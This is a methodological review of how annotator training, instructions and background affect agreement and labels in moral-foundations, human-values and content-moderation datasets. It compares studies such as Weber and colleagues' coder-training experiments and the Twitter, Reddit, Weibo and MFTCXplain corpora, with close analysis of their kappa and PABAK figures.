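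Workers who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the other group did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63.3 per cent of the meals that people found hard to judge.

Arithmetic could explain part of such a gap. A worker with a 10 per cent chance of ticking each of three doubtful features has a 27 per cent chance of ticking at least one, while a worker who gives a single overall verdict has only one opportunity to say yes. Arithmetic can't explain the whole gap, because workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told the workers marking features what the setting was, such as an office or school. The order in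 which workers gave their verdict and marked the features made no significant difference, and neither did asking about "compliance" instead of "violation".

They suggest that people are more likely to give the benefit of the doubt on a verdict, which could harm somebody, than on a feature, where a mistake is only an inaccurate description. This is plausible, but their workers judged pictures of food under an imaginary policy, so nobody was at risk. They recruited workers for the conditions in successive batches, which is a weaker design than assigning each person at random, but they report that the gap remained when they controlled for demographic differences.

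The comments are the closest case to moral annotation, but they provide the weakest evidence. Only 3.5 per cent of them received significantly different labels under the two methods, which could be due to chance, since the test for each comment allowed a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The figure rose to about 10 per cent when workers who marked features also knew that the comments should be respectful, and the average difference across all 2,000 comments is significant. The effect therefore probably exists for text, but most comments would get the same label under either method.

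The team then trained models on both sets of labels and tested how well they predicted the direct verdicts on items they had not seen. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels at random, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, using a larger language model with the feature labels improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while keeping the smaller model and switching to verdict labels improved it by about 5.5 per cent, though results on the comments varied a lot from run to run.

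The test was scored against people's verdicts, so software trained on verdicts was bound to have an advantage. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an automated moderator is supposed to reproduce human judgement. They also say it is an open question whether the correct way to judge is to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then justify it.

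Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. They call annotation descriptive when people report what an item contains, and normative when people judge whether it breaks a rule. They therefore class both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive, because annotators in both say whether a tweet is hateful, not whether it violates a policy. Ross and colleagues' question about banning comes closer to what Balagopalan and colleagues call normative. A moral codebook that lists the signs of cheating is prescriptive in Röttger's terms but descriptive in Balagopalan's.

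### The same question for different people

Instructions matter less if the annotators' own characteristics determine the labels. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Whose truth is it anyway?* with about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants read a statement by a political party and said whether the party was in favour of something, against it, or took no stance. The researchers varied the statement and kept the question the same.

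Some participants saw a clear statement, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult." Others saw one that mentioned the topic without proposing anything, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders." For some, the researchers replaced the party's name with "X".

Participants almost always gave the expected answer for clear statements. When statements were vague, most participants read a stance into them, usually a negative one. In an exploratory analysis, they did so about 85 per cent of the time when they saw the party's name and about 80 per cent when they didn't.

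The researchers had expected people to misread parties far from their own politics, but ideological distance had no overall effect, and only small effects for vague statements, which differed between the countries. The effect of political knowledge also differed by country. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that personal characteristics can interfere with annotators' judgement, but the evidence is rather thin, because they preregistered (published in advance) their hypotheses and analysis plan only for the Dutch study. They also tested many combinations of country, definition and characteristic, some of which would probably show an effect by chance.

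Hate speech labels may depend more on who does the labelling. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a 2016 study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, though both groups had received training.

The Dutch and American results also depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer, which participants never saw. Under the strict definition, the only one in the original plan, a statement has a stance only if it specifies a change and its direction, so "no stance" is the right answer to every vague sentence. The researchers later added a lenient definition that accepts either "in favour" or "against" for most of the vague sentences, because readers use what they know about a party. For example, answering "against" to "Democrats say the tax system should be implemented differently" was wrong under the strict definition but right under the lenient one. A team annotating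 moral labels makes the same kind of decision when it writes the answer key for a qualification test.

### Agreement and labels can change separately

| Study | Change in instructions | Agreement | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Short definition → detailed guidelines | Kappa .15 → .78 | Similar total if all groups are on the same side; overlap not reported |
| Ross and colleagues | No definition → Twitter's definition | No consistent change | "Ban" 17.6% → 32.6% |
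| Sap and colleagues | Tweet only → writer's likely race | Not reported by condition | "Offensive to anyone" 42.5% → 30.1% |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Spot features → judge the violation | Considerable variation in both | Up to 15–20 points fewer violations |

The rows for Röttger and Ross show why a project should report the share of items that received each label alongside its kappa. If a team replaces its short definition with a detailed one halfway through annotation, kappa may rise while the share of posts labeled "harm" falls. A psychologist comparing posts labeled before and after the switch would then mistake the new instruction for a change in how people talk.

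All four experiments compare one set of labels with another, and none can show which set is better without an outside criterion. That criterion depends on what the labels are for. A platform can check whether annotators' decisions match those of the people who wrote its policy. Sap and colleagues can ask speakers of African American English what a phrase means. If the labels are supposed to predict human verdicts, as in Balagopalan and colleagues' work, those verdicts are the criterion by definition.

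Moral foundations researchers have no such authority to consult, but van der Velden and colleagues make a distinction that narrows the problem. A study that draws conclusions about a text's author may need a consistent definition and extensive training. A study of how the audience understood the text should not impose a single correct reading, because it is meant to study the variation between readers.

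## Comparisons of heavily and lightly trained moral coders

When a study is about how an audience reads a text, training the coders has a drawback, so it matters how much agreement the training adds. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) reports that it added very little for moral foundations in news articles. In the first four of the paper's six studies, people with very different amounts of training did the same task. In the last two, hundreds of people with hardly any training did a simpler one.

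### Agreement in earlier studies

Weber and colleagues started from twelve earlier studies in which people had coded moral foundations in sermons, interviews, newspaper articles, television programmes and other material. They put the reported reliabilities at .73 to 1.00, but their table also includes a few figures just below .70 and two alphas of 0. The zeros come from a study of children's television in which at least one of the two coders marked authority and purity as absent every time. The same two coders had alphas of 1.00 for fairness and loyalty. Five of the twelve studies pooled several foundations into one figure, which can hide low reliability for a single foundation.

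In one line of this research, coders typically train for two to three months, coding examples together, discussing the rules aloud and doing weekly assignments. At least five of the researchers on one paper had long experience of such work. For its own studies, the team built an online platform that gave every coder the same instruction and collected each person's labels separately.

### Four groups, one task

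The coders read politics articles published between 2013 and 2015 by the *New York Times*, Reuters, CBS News and the *Washington Post*. Everyone first did about an hour of online training, which included descriptions of each foundation, step-by-step guidelines, practice articles and comprehension checks that they had to pass. For each article, they then chose the most salient of the usual five foundations and a proposed sixth, liberty/oppression, or marked the article as having no moral content. They also chose a second foundation, and did the same for up to four people or organisations in the article.

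The groups differed in what they did besides this hour.

- Nineteen honours students at Michigan State University took a seminar on the theory, with about two and a half hours a week of meetings and practice. They were going to present their results at a conference. The paper calls the seminars year-long in one place and speaks of 10 weeks of training in another.
- Three research assistants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, attended a weekly one-hour meeting for two academic quarters.
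- About 225 Santa Barbara students did only the hour, for course credit.

| | Seminar | Weekly meeting | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 19 | 3 | 225 |
| Articles | 413 | 374 | 40 |
| Mean kappa, main foundation | .20 | .15 | .13 |
| Mean alpha, main foundation | .14 | .10 | .11 |
| Mean alpha, main or second foundation | .18 | .14 | .17 |
| Mean kappa, people and organisations | .21 | .14 | .09 |

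The figures are averages over pairs of coders. Training raised agreement most for people and organisations, where kappa more than doubled, but every average in the table is well below .70.

Weber and colleagues did not assign people to these groups at random, and the groups differed in motivation and university as well as training. This probably makes the training look more effective than it was, since honours students with a conference ahead of them had more reason to take care. The small samples are a bigger problem. Three coders make only three pairs, so the result in the middle column is close to anecdotal. The students in the last column coded about eight articles each, and their pairwise kappas ranged from −1 to 1. Their average is more reliable than any single pair's kappa, but it is still rough.

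The team also used a regression on 9,869 pairs to predict which would agree. Pairs agreed less on articles with a more varied vocabulary. They agreed more when they were confident in their labels and when they had similar views on questions such as whether society should forgive rule-breakers. Party affiliation, gender and age had small effects. The number of moral words in the articles made no difference, except for words about purity.

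Together, these factors explained about 5 per cent of the variation. Weber and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that disagreement is partly signal, but most of the variation remains unexplained. They also say that these factors matter even among extensively trained coders. The regression can hardly support that, because the two better-trained groups contain only 174 pairs in total and at least 98 per cent of the data must come from students with one hour of training.

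### Were the published figures inflated?

Careful training yielded a kappa of .20, while earlier studies reported .7 and above. Weber and colleagues suspect that coders in published studies are often not independent. Some are the investigators themselves, and others talk to each other during training or even during coding, so they adapt to one another and perhaps to the results the investigators hope for. Weber and colleagues consider the independence of coders on their own platform a major reason for its lower figures, and they question whether other studies have sacrificed validity for reliability. They acknowledge that a proper answer would need a meta-analysis, for which the field is not ready.

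The earlier example of coders retested on passages they had already discussed shows that this could well happen, but the six studies are a weak test of it. The honours students had weekly training meetings, and the research assistants used theirs to discuss problems and clear up questions, yet both groups agreed poorly. Perhaps they talked about practice examples and not the articles that counted. The paper's table also includes a counterexample, a study of ten film summaries in which two of the investigators did the coding and reached an alpha of only .68.

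The coders also answered different questions. In most earlier studies they judged whether each foundation was present, or how strongly, whereas Weber's coders had to choose the most salient one. Hoover and colleagues also found that annotators agree much less on the most salient foundation. Having to choose one can lower kappa even among coders who notice the same foundations. Suppose five foundations are equally common, and two coders notice the same three in each article, but each names one of those three at random as the main one. They match a third of the time, chance agreement is a fifth, and kappa is about .17.

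The alpha for "main or second foundation" in the table counts a pair of coders as agreeing if either foundation matched. If coders had only ranked the same foundations differently, this lenient alpha should have been far higher than the strict one. It was only .04 to .06 higher, so coders must also have differed over which foundations were present.

The type of text may also affect agreement. Weber and colleagues call news a worst case, because reporters try not to moralise, while drama makes its moral conflicts explicit. However, in a 2013 study, Feinberg and Willer had seven people rate 232 newspaper articles from 0 to 6 on each foundation, and reported an alpha of .73. This result, which Weber and colleagues acknowledge, suggests that coders can agree reasonably well on news when they rate each foundation separately, unless those seven coders influenced each other. To find out, a team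 would have to ask coders who never meet to code the same articles with and without separate ratings for each foundation.

### The highlighting task

Weber and colleagues concluded that the traditional method was wrong for moral content. According to Moral Foundations Theory, moral judgement is mostly fast and intuitive, so they were not surprised that deliberate training failed to override it. Like Aroyo and Welty, they stopped treating disagreement as error. They modelled their approach on EyeWire, a project in which members of the public trace neurons in mouse retinas in small steps that are useful only when combined.

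In the new task, the researchers assigned each coder a foundation for an article, and the coder highlighted any passages related to that foundation. Training consisted of short texts, examples and a seven-minute video. A crib sheet gave five rules, the last of which was "when in doubt, don't highlight". Even this intuitive task had a default rule like those in codebooks.

In the fifth study, 227 students highlighted 20 articles. For the sixth, the team recruited 854 Americans through the online research platform Prolific Academic, and 557 finished. They worked on about a thousand articles, with at most 15 people on each. Roughly 69 per cent were Democrats and 22 per cent Republicans.

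Kappa doesn't suit free highlighting, so the team devised another measure:

1. Reduce each highlight to the stems of its words, leaving out words such as "the" and giving less weight to common ones.
2. Calculate how similar its wording is to that of every other highlight in the same article.
3. Average these similarities separately for each foundation.
4. Count a match if the highlight is closest, on average, to others made for its own foundation.

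With five foundations, guessing would produce a match about 20 per cent of the time. As a check, the team used a program to generate 100 datasets of highlights, realistic in number and length but with random starting words and foundations, and scored them in the same way.

The students' highlights matched between 23 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the foundation and on whether they had learned one foundation or all five. The public's matched between 22 and 31 per cent of the time. The 31 per cent was for purity, where the small number of coders per article inflated even the random scores. The published results imply that random highlights would have matched about 25 per cent of the time for purity and 19 per cent for the other foundations, so real people did three to six percentage points better than chance.

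These gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, because the public made nearly 69,000 highlights, enough to detect even a small effect. But the gaps are small, and the students had an easier task because the team had picked their 20 articles for relatively high agreement in the earlier studies.

Weber and colleagues call this level of agreement acceptable. But the earlier coders disagreed about which foundation an article expressed, and the new task assigns each coder a foundation to look for. Coders looking for harm will naturally mark different words from those looking for unfairness. The matches show that people can follow the assignment somewhat better than a random program. They don't show that two people would agree on whether an article is about harm, so they don't establish whether highlighting is more reliable than the old task.

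The first four studies provide a better argument for the crowd. If we treat a kappa of .13 as the correlation between two coders, the average of 20 lightly trained people has a reliability of about .75. With a kappa of .20, 12 people reach the same figure. On this task, a seminar therefore improved reliability about as much as adding eight people with an hour of training each, so it is hard to justify if the study can recruit online. However, averaging does not remove misconceptions that coders share, and a crowd that is 69 per cent Democratic may well have some.

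The claim of greater validity has less support. Weber and colleagues argue that a large and varied crowd resembles the public whose reactions communication researchers want to understand. This is reasonable, but none of the six studies compared labels with an outside criterion.

### A dictionary made from the crowd's highlights

Some of the same researchers later used the public's highlights to build a tool for scoring text automatically. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) gives each of 3,270 words a weight for every foundation. The weight is the number of times people assigned to that foundation highlighted the word, divided by the number of times they saw it. If people looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight is .8. A text's score is the average weight of its words.

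Unlike the 2018 paper, this one tested its dictionary against measures other than agreement, using 1,985 news articles that nobody had highlighted. The dictionary's scores explained 2.9 per cent of the variation in how often people shared the articles on Facebook, compared with 0.8 and 0.7 per cent for two older dictionaries. That is still a small proportion, and sharing is a rather indirect sign that a dictionary has found moral content.

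The results for news topics are mixed. The new care scores correlated at .36 with whether an article was about killing and at .28 with whether it was about wounding. For the older dictionaries, the correlations were .37 for killing and about .40 for wounding. Hopp and colleagues regard the new scores' wider gap between the two topics as a strength, because killing is the graver act, but it is at least as natural to conclude that the older dictionaries did better on wounding. The new scores also separated the conservative site Breitbart from the liberal *Huffington Post* in the expected directions, though Hopp and colleagues acknowledge that the partisan differences were slight. None of the analyses was preregistered.

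So the highlights contain some moral signal. The tests provide little evidence about training, because the comparisons were with word lists that small groups of researchers had drawn up or extended, not with labels from trained coders on the same articles. Hopp and colleagues cite the 2018 studies as showing that extensive training improves neither reliability nor validity, but those studies measured only agreement.

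A later comparison makes it harder to treat any of these dictionaries as a standard. In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) applied several automatic measures, including the new dictionary, to 810 manifestos from 29 countries and got very different results. When they repeated an earlier study of party ideology and moral language, the choice of measure could reverse the direction of an effect. Hopp also co-wrote the paper on the new dictionary, so the criticism comes partly from one of its creators. The disagreement implies that at least one of the measures is wrong, but not which one.

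### May the author of a codebook also be a coder?

The dispute about independence resurfaced in 2021 over a study of protest messages. In *Moral framing and information virality in social movements*, Wang and Liu hand-coded tweets with the hashtag #HongKongPoliceBrutality and found that tweets framed in terms of care spread further. Hopp and Weber praised the work but questioned its procedures in *Reflections on extracting moral foundations from media content* (2021). Wang and Liu replied that manual coding, crowd coding and automatic scoring are compatible, and that researchers should choose among them based on context.

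In their *Rejoinder* (2021), Hopp and Weber insisted that reliability estimates are unbiased only if the labels of the people who create a codebook stay independent of the coders' labels. They also recommended highlighting by "an optimally trained crowd", which leaves room for some training.

Reliability estimates can be too high when the researchers who wrote a codebook also do the coding. Suppose two researchers write a codebook for protest tweets and, over weeks of conversation, come to label every complaint about police violence as care and never as authority. If they don't write this rule down and then code the tweets themselves, their kappa will partly reflect those conversations. Another team using the same codebook would get a lower kappa, which is the figure a reliability estimate is meant to predict.

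Guideline authors can still label items in a prescriptive project. They know best what the rule was meant to cover, so their labels are a good standard for checking whether coders have understood it. The team has to report that comparison separately from the agreement among coders. The influence of unwritten understandings varies between projects. They can't have contributed much in Bolognesi and colleagues' study, where novices who had only the written materials agreed almost as well as the people who had attended all the training.

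### Why training sometimes fails

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, guidelines raised kappa from about 0.2 to 0.78 without any meetings. But their annotators answered only one yes/no question and probably disagreed mostly about a single boundary, so a few written decisions could settle many disputes.

No single rule would settle most disagreements about moral foundations in news articles. Weber and colleagues report the choices of one pair of seminar-trained coders on 126 articles. The two agreed on 53, and their disagreements on the other 73 were spread over 23 of the 30 possible combinations, counting which coder chose which foundation. The most common combination, care for one coder and fairness for the other, accounted for ten. Six foundations form 15 pairs, and a codebook would need a rule for each pair on which foundation to choose when both are present. Moral Foundations Theory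 doesn't supply those rules.

The seminars could have taught students the theory without helping them choose between foundations. Röttger's annotators who had only a definition reached a kappa of 0.15, in the same range as Weber's groups. The comparison is loose because Weber's coders also had step-by-step guidelines and worked examples, but Weber's paper mentions no rule for choosing between two foundations in the same article.

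The instructions may also have worked against the training. Weber and colleagues took their definitions and coding instructions from a research tradition in which, as they describe it, coders report how a text activates their own moral intuitions. In Röttger's terms, this is a descriptive task. A seminar can teach students what the purity foundation is, but it gives them no reason to react to an article in the same way as one another.

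A team that wanted higher agreement could write the missing rules. "If an official breaks the law, mark authority, even if the article complains of unfairness" would probably work as well as Röttger's guidelines did. But the trained coders would then share an arbitrary rule, and it would move articles about corruption out of the fairness count. Asking a separate yes/no question for each foundation avoids this rule, because a coder can mark both, though someone still has to decide how much of a complaint is enough. Feinberg and Willer's .73 on newspaper articles fits this account, since their coders rated each foundation separately, but it would fit equally well if the coders had influenced each other.

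## Training and reported agreement in moral and value datasets

Most of the main public datasets of moral labels used training much like Weber's seminars, in which students learned Moral Foundations Theory and practised together before labelling thousands of posts. The teams report agreement in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the papers describe the procedures in enough detail to show what some of the figures mean.

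### Four datasets on moral foundations

The thirteen student annotators of the Twitter corpus came from the University of Southern California. When they disagreed in the early stages, they discussed the tweet and sometimes changed the label. Their instructions also asked them to log difficult cases and discuss them with the others. Hoover and colleagues collected data on each annotator's political views and moral values for other researchers to use. Ten of the thirteen called themselves at least slightly liberal, and two leaned conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5, their concern averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. Annotators who care little about purity may be slow to notice it, and measuring their agreement won't detect this if they share the tendency.

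The same research group later ran a larger training programme for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-seven undergraduates spent two months on lectures, readings, discussions and practice rounds with agreement checks. As with the Twitter corpus, they discussed early disagreements and changed some labels. The team then kept five annotators, chosen for their agreement scores and their commitment to the project, and at least three of them labelled each of the 16,123 comments.

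The Reddit codebook also changed the categories, following a newer version of the theory that splits fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). The annotators who disagreed earlier about the neighbour's pension could now agree that the complaint is about proportionality. Another label, "thin morality", covers moral judgements that don't clearly belong to any foundation, such as calling somebody a good guy. The abortion post arguably fits this label, because "reprehensible" condemns something without giving a reason, but the codebook treats the post as one that could be either equality or purity, and has annotators record how confident they are.

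*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 labelled comments from the Chinese social media site Weibo on seven topics, including animal protection and real estate. The three annotators were undergraduates with "in-depth training" of unstated length. They discussed the comments they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, but the paper also says that two votes out of three decided each label. It is unclear how these two procedures fit together, or whether the researchers calculated kappa before or after the discussions. A kappa of .45 on one topic suggests they calculated it before, since full consensus would have given 1.

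The fourth dataset, *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), has moral labels for 3,000 tweets, many of them hate speech, in four languages, and marks the words that justify each label. Five graduate students labelled the tweets, two working on the Portuguese ones and one each on the English, Italian and Persian ones. The team could therefore calculate agreement only for the 1,067 Portuguese tweets. For the other 1,933 it relied on continuing discussion between annotators and researchers, which may well have improved the labels but doesn't show whether a second annotator would have chosen the same ones.

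| | Twitter | Reddit | Weibo | MFTCXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 13 undergraduates | 5 undergraduates, from 27 | 3 undergraduates | 5 graduate students |
| Training | Repeated sessions | Two months | "In-depth", length not given | Lectures, readings, practice with feedback |
| Disagreements | Discussed early on, some labels changed | Discussed early on, some labels changed | Discussed until consensus | One round of discussion after labelling (Portuguese) |
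| Kappa | −.10 to .64 by label and topic | Mostly "low" | .45 to .92 by topic | .61 to .80 for seven labels, above .80 for four (Portuguese) |
| PABAK | .47 to .98 by label and topic | "Medium to high" | .50 to .91 by topic | Not used |
| Individual labels | Released | Released, annotators' backgrounds on request | Not mentioned | Released with agreements and disagreements |

The Twitter figures cover the ten moral labels and leave out the hurricane tweets because the published table probably contains a copying error.

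The first and last columns differ sharply, although both teams used versions of the same codebook. In the Twitter corpus, kappa ranges by topic from .07 to .28 for degradation and from .05 to .53 for subversion. In MFTCXplain, both are above .80. The MFTCXplain team says that its discussion round cleared up some misunderstandings of the task and improved the scores. The MFTCXplain kappas therefore seem to measure agreement between two people who had compared their answers, whereas the Twitter annotators labelled most of their tweets independently.

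Factors other than the discussion may explain part of the gap. The Portuguese tweets all date from the day in April 2020 when Brazil's justice minister resigned, so the two annotators probably saw many similar posts and could settle on a consistent reading of them. They could also assign at most three labels per tweet. The annotators agreed less on their reasons than on the labels. The words they highlighted to justify their choices had an average similarity of .631, where 1 means identical selections.

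### Two datasets of human values

Other teams label the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which Epstein and colleagues also used. The Touché human-values dataset, by Johannes Kiesel and colleagues, covers short arguments for policy positions. Crowd workers chose from a list of 54 statements taken from survey questions, and the researchers had already assigned each statement to a value. "Have life accepted as is", for example, counts as humility. This makes the task easier for people with little training, but the researchers have settled much of the meaning of humility before anyone reads an argument.

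Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), who include Kiesel, took the opposite approach in *ValuesML*, recruiting people with research experience in values to label 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. All 66 annotators had the same training and followed the same protocol. The leaders of the nine language groups met the central team regularly to go through examples and resolve ambiguities. Another 21 experts, called curators, then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

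Annotators marked the passage that expressed a value and recorded whether the value was presented as attained or constrained. The same policy can appear in one article as a guarantee of freedom and in another as a threat to safety. Annotators could choose "ambiguous" when the distinction was unclear, so the dataset records some of the uncertainty that a yes/no label would omit.

Scharfbillig and colleagues defend the use of experts by arguing that their judgements are more consistent and closer to the theory, and therefore more valid. They don't claim that experts' agreement is high. Citing a 2023 study, they note that experts' alpha is typically only about .10 to .11 higher than that of non-experts. This is close to Weber's result, where seminar students had a kappa .07 higher than students with an hour of training.

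This argument is stronger for Schwartz's values than it would be for fairness in the everyday sense, because Schwartz defined his categories in writing, and people who have studied them are the right ones to say what "security" means in his theory. They have less authority over what a sentence about border controls expresses to an ordinary reader. Epstein and colleagues asked ordinary Americans about the same 19 values and found low agreement. Their labels record the public's reading rather than the theory's, so neither dataset can be used to correct the other.

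Curation also limits what an agreement statistic can show, because a kappa or alpha among the annotators measures their agreement before curation. The reliability of the final labels depends on whether a second set of curators would have made the same decisions.

### Purity in the hate speech tweets

Nearly all of the 4,961 tweets in the hate speech part of the Twitter corpus had exactly three annotators, so the kappa of .10 and PABAK of .98 for purity are enough to estimate how the annotators used that label.

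Raw agreement was about 99 per cent and kappa was only .10, which implies chance agreement of (0.99 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 98.9 per cent. Chance agreement is that high when each annotator marks about 0.56 per cent of the tweets, or 28 tweets, as purity. Three annotators would then have made about 80 purity marks in total, although the published figures are rounded and the total could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 100.

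The six tweets that received the purity label account for at most about 18 of the purity marks. Most of the others must come from tweets that only one of the three annotators marked as purity. If one annotator marked a tweet as purity, the chance that a given colleague had also marked it was only about one in ten.

The PABAK indicates that two annotators will almost always give the same answer about purity in these tweets, but two people who always answered no would also agree. The kappa indicates that one annotator's purity mark is hardly any evidence that another would see purity too. A researcher could reasonably use the PABAK to argue that hate speech rarely appeals to purity, but one who wants examples of such appeals needs the kappa and has six tweets to work with.

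Degradation, the vice paired with purity, shows how strongly PABAK depends on a label's rarity. In the same tweets, its kappa is .07 and its PABAK is .80. By the same arithmetic, annotators used this label about ten times as often as purity, and when one annotator applied it, the chance that another did too was about one in eight. They applied it as inconsistently as purity, so its PABAK is lower than purity's .98 almost entirely because they used it more often.

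Hoover and colleagues attribute their low kappas to the rarity of moral content, and the Reddit paper gives the same explanation. Cao and colleagues say that addressing prevalence brings greater consistency. Rarity can be only part of the explanation, though. Harm was the most common moral label among the tweets about All Lives Matter, at 735 of 4,424, yet its kappa is .20, and its PABAK of .49 is the lowest of any moral label on that topic. Those annotators disagreed about harm for some other reason, such as how directly a tweet must condemn it.

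For Weibo comments about animal protection, the team reports a kappa of .92 and a PABAK of .90. Fleiss' kappa, which the team cites, can't be higher than PABAK if both cover the same categories, because PABAK uses the lowest possible value for chance agreement. Either one of the figures is wrong or the team calculated them on different sets of labels.

### A warning against too much agreement

Hoover and colleagues warn that focusing too much on maximising agreement can inflate it artificially and suppress the natural variability of moral sentiment. They told their annotators to aim for consistency but not to take shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement. Trager and colleagues repeat the warning in the Reddit paper, citing the Twitter corpus.

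The appendix of the Weibo paper takes a passage on coder training from the Twitter corpus codebook, following it sentence by sentence and keeping its example of the abortion post. Both texts say that low consensus among trained coders may mean that the link between a text and a moral foundation is weak or even illusory. The codebook says that training coders to minimise disagreement "does not change this fact but rather hides it", and the appendix says that it "does not change this reality but conceals it". Both end by advising teams not to fabricate agreement.

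The warning appears in three papers but has a single origin, so three teams did not reach it independently. The Twitter and Reddit corpora come from the same university and share several authors, including Morteza Dehghani, and the Weibo text paraphrases their codebook.

The Twitter team followed its own warning fairly well. Its low kappas are evidence of that, since the team could have raised them by continuing to discuss and merge labels. However, the paper doesn't report how many labels changed after the early discussions or whether the published statistics include the changed labels. Its advice about shortcuts is also hard to apply, because the main text tells annotators to avoid heuristics that raise agreement, while the codebook says that training should give them "a few heuristics" and lists anchor words for every label. Hoover and colleagues write that resolving disagreements starts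 to inflate reliability "at some point", but they don't specify when.

The Reddit team's selection of annotators is harder to defend. The team chose five of 27 annotators partly by their agreement scores. This favours people who answer like their colleagues, and it can remove consistent minority views, as a qualification test can. Some of the other 22 may have been careless or short of time, and the team was right not to rely on those who were. But the selection also treats some variation between annotators as poor performance, despite the warning that such variation is natural. The confidence ratings are consistent with the warning, because an annotator can choose a label and still record doubt about it.

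The Weibo team had its annotators discuss every disagreement until they agreed, although its own appendix advises against this. The appendix also keeps the Twitter team's advice to record only whether each foundation is present, but when annotators gave a comment several labels, as they often did, the team kept only the most significant one. The published counts for the five foundations and the non-moral category add up to 25,671, the number of comments, so every comment has one label. Later users can't tell which comments also expressed something else.

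MFTCXplain adapted the same codebook but left out the warning. One heading in the printed version still mentions "handling ambiguity", but no passage on ambiguity follows it. The paper does acknowledge that discussion raised the scores. It would have been more useful to also report kappa from before the discussion, to show how much of the agreement came from it.

The warning applies less strongly to ValuesML. Its team wants labels that follow Schwartz's theory, so it has good reason to treat an annotator who departs from the theory as mistaken and to have curators correct the label. The moral foundations teams have a harder problem because they train annotators in a theory but also want to preserve the annotators' personal judgements. Their papers don't specify which should take priority when the two conflict.

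### What later users do with the labels

Many users of these datasets need a single label for each post and use the majority vote. Trager and colleagues list studies that measure how well language models match human moral judgement by comparing them with the labels in the Reddit corpus. Those labels are the majority view of five students at one university, who were chosen partly because they agreed with each other. In three of MFTCXplain's four languages, English, Italian and Persian, each label is one person's view. MFTCXplain reports that the language models it tested had F1 scores below .35 for moral labels, and concludes that they have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. This may be right, but without a second annotator nobody knows what score another person would have had on the tweets in those three languages.

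The Reddit team also tested whether labels carry over between corpora by training a model on Reddit comments, using it to label the Twitter corpus, and comparing its F1 with that of a model trained on Twitter labels.

| | Trained on Twitter | Trained on Reddit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .75 | .53 | .22 |
| Fairness | .82 | .35 | .47 |
| Loyalty | .58 | .38 | .20 |
| Authority | .65 | .38 | .27 |
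| Purity | .54 | .28 | .26 |

Trager and colleagues find these results encouraging because the model keeps some of its performance on the new platform. Performance drops for all five foundations, as expected when a model moves to a platform with different topics and much shorter posts. It drops about twice as much for fairness as for the others, and fairness is the only foundation that the Reddit codebook redefined. The team counted a tweet as fairness if the model found either equality or proportionality in it. The Twitter annotators had marked fairness in 76 per cent of the tweets counted this way, but the model missed 77 per cent of the tweets that they had marked.

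One likely reason is that the Twitter codebook lists "honesty" and "dishonest" among its anchor words for fairness, while the Reddit codebook's example words for equality and proportionality include neither. A post calling a politician a liar could then count as fairness in the Twitter corpus but not in the Reddit corpus. Although the two groups of annotators came from the same university and had similar training, they seem to have learned different rules about fairness.

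*Noise audits improve moral foundation classification* (Negar Mokhberian, Frederic Hopp and others, 2022) looked for annotations that were probably errors and tested whether software learned better without them. Hopp had also worked on the crowd-sourced dictionary, which relies on differences between people that an audit like this could remove. The audit is useful if the discarded labels are mistakes. But removing minority readings would also make the remaining labels easier to predict, so a better classification score doesn't show which kind the audit removed.

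More recent work tries to model the people who disagree. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained a language model called BERT to predict which label a particular annotator of the Twitter corpus would give a tweet. They compared three versions:

- The first knows only the text, so it makes the same prediction for every annotator.
- The second adds three numbers for each annotator, which represent how inclined that person is to mark the virtue, the vice or neither.
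- The third learns a full set of weights for each annotator, so the same wording can count for more with one person than with another.

On tweets the models had not seen, the average F1 (out of 100) was 62.6 for the first version, 66.8 for the second and 72.8 for the third. The gain from the first to the third was largest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and smallest for fairness, from 69.7 to 74.9.

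A model can't learn to predict random slips, so some of the annotators' disagreement must be stable. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence of individual moral perspectives, and argue that models trained on aggregated labels hide the variation. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because an annotator who misunderstood "authority" in training and kept repeating the mistake would be just as predictable as one with an unusual view of authority. About two-fifths of the total gain also appears in the second version, whose only information about the annotators is how readily each one uses each label. These differences may come from different thresholds for marking a post, which a clearer rule could remove without changing anyone's moral outlook.

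The study also found that the Twitter corpus's annotators worked in separate clusters, and that some of them never labelled the same tweets as others. Kappa and alpha can therefore measure agreement within a cluster, but not whether different clusters used "purity" in the same way. Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators, whereas the corpus paper describes thirteen. If the higher number is right, the published information about annotators' political views and moral values covers only about half of the people who labelled the tweets.

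Trager and colleagues tried a similar approach on the Reddit corpus and found only modest gains from modelling individual annotators, mostly for those who differed more from the majority. The smaller effect could be due to their different models and platform. It could also be because the team had already let go of 22 of its 27 trainees, partly for their agreement scores, which left less individual variation for the models to learn. The team could test this if it still has the practice labels of the trainees it let go.

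## Trained raters and written policies in AI development

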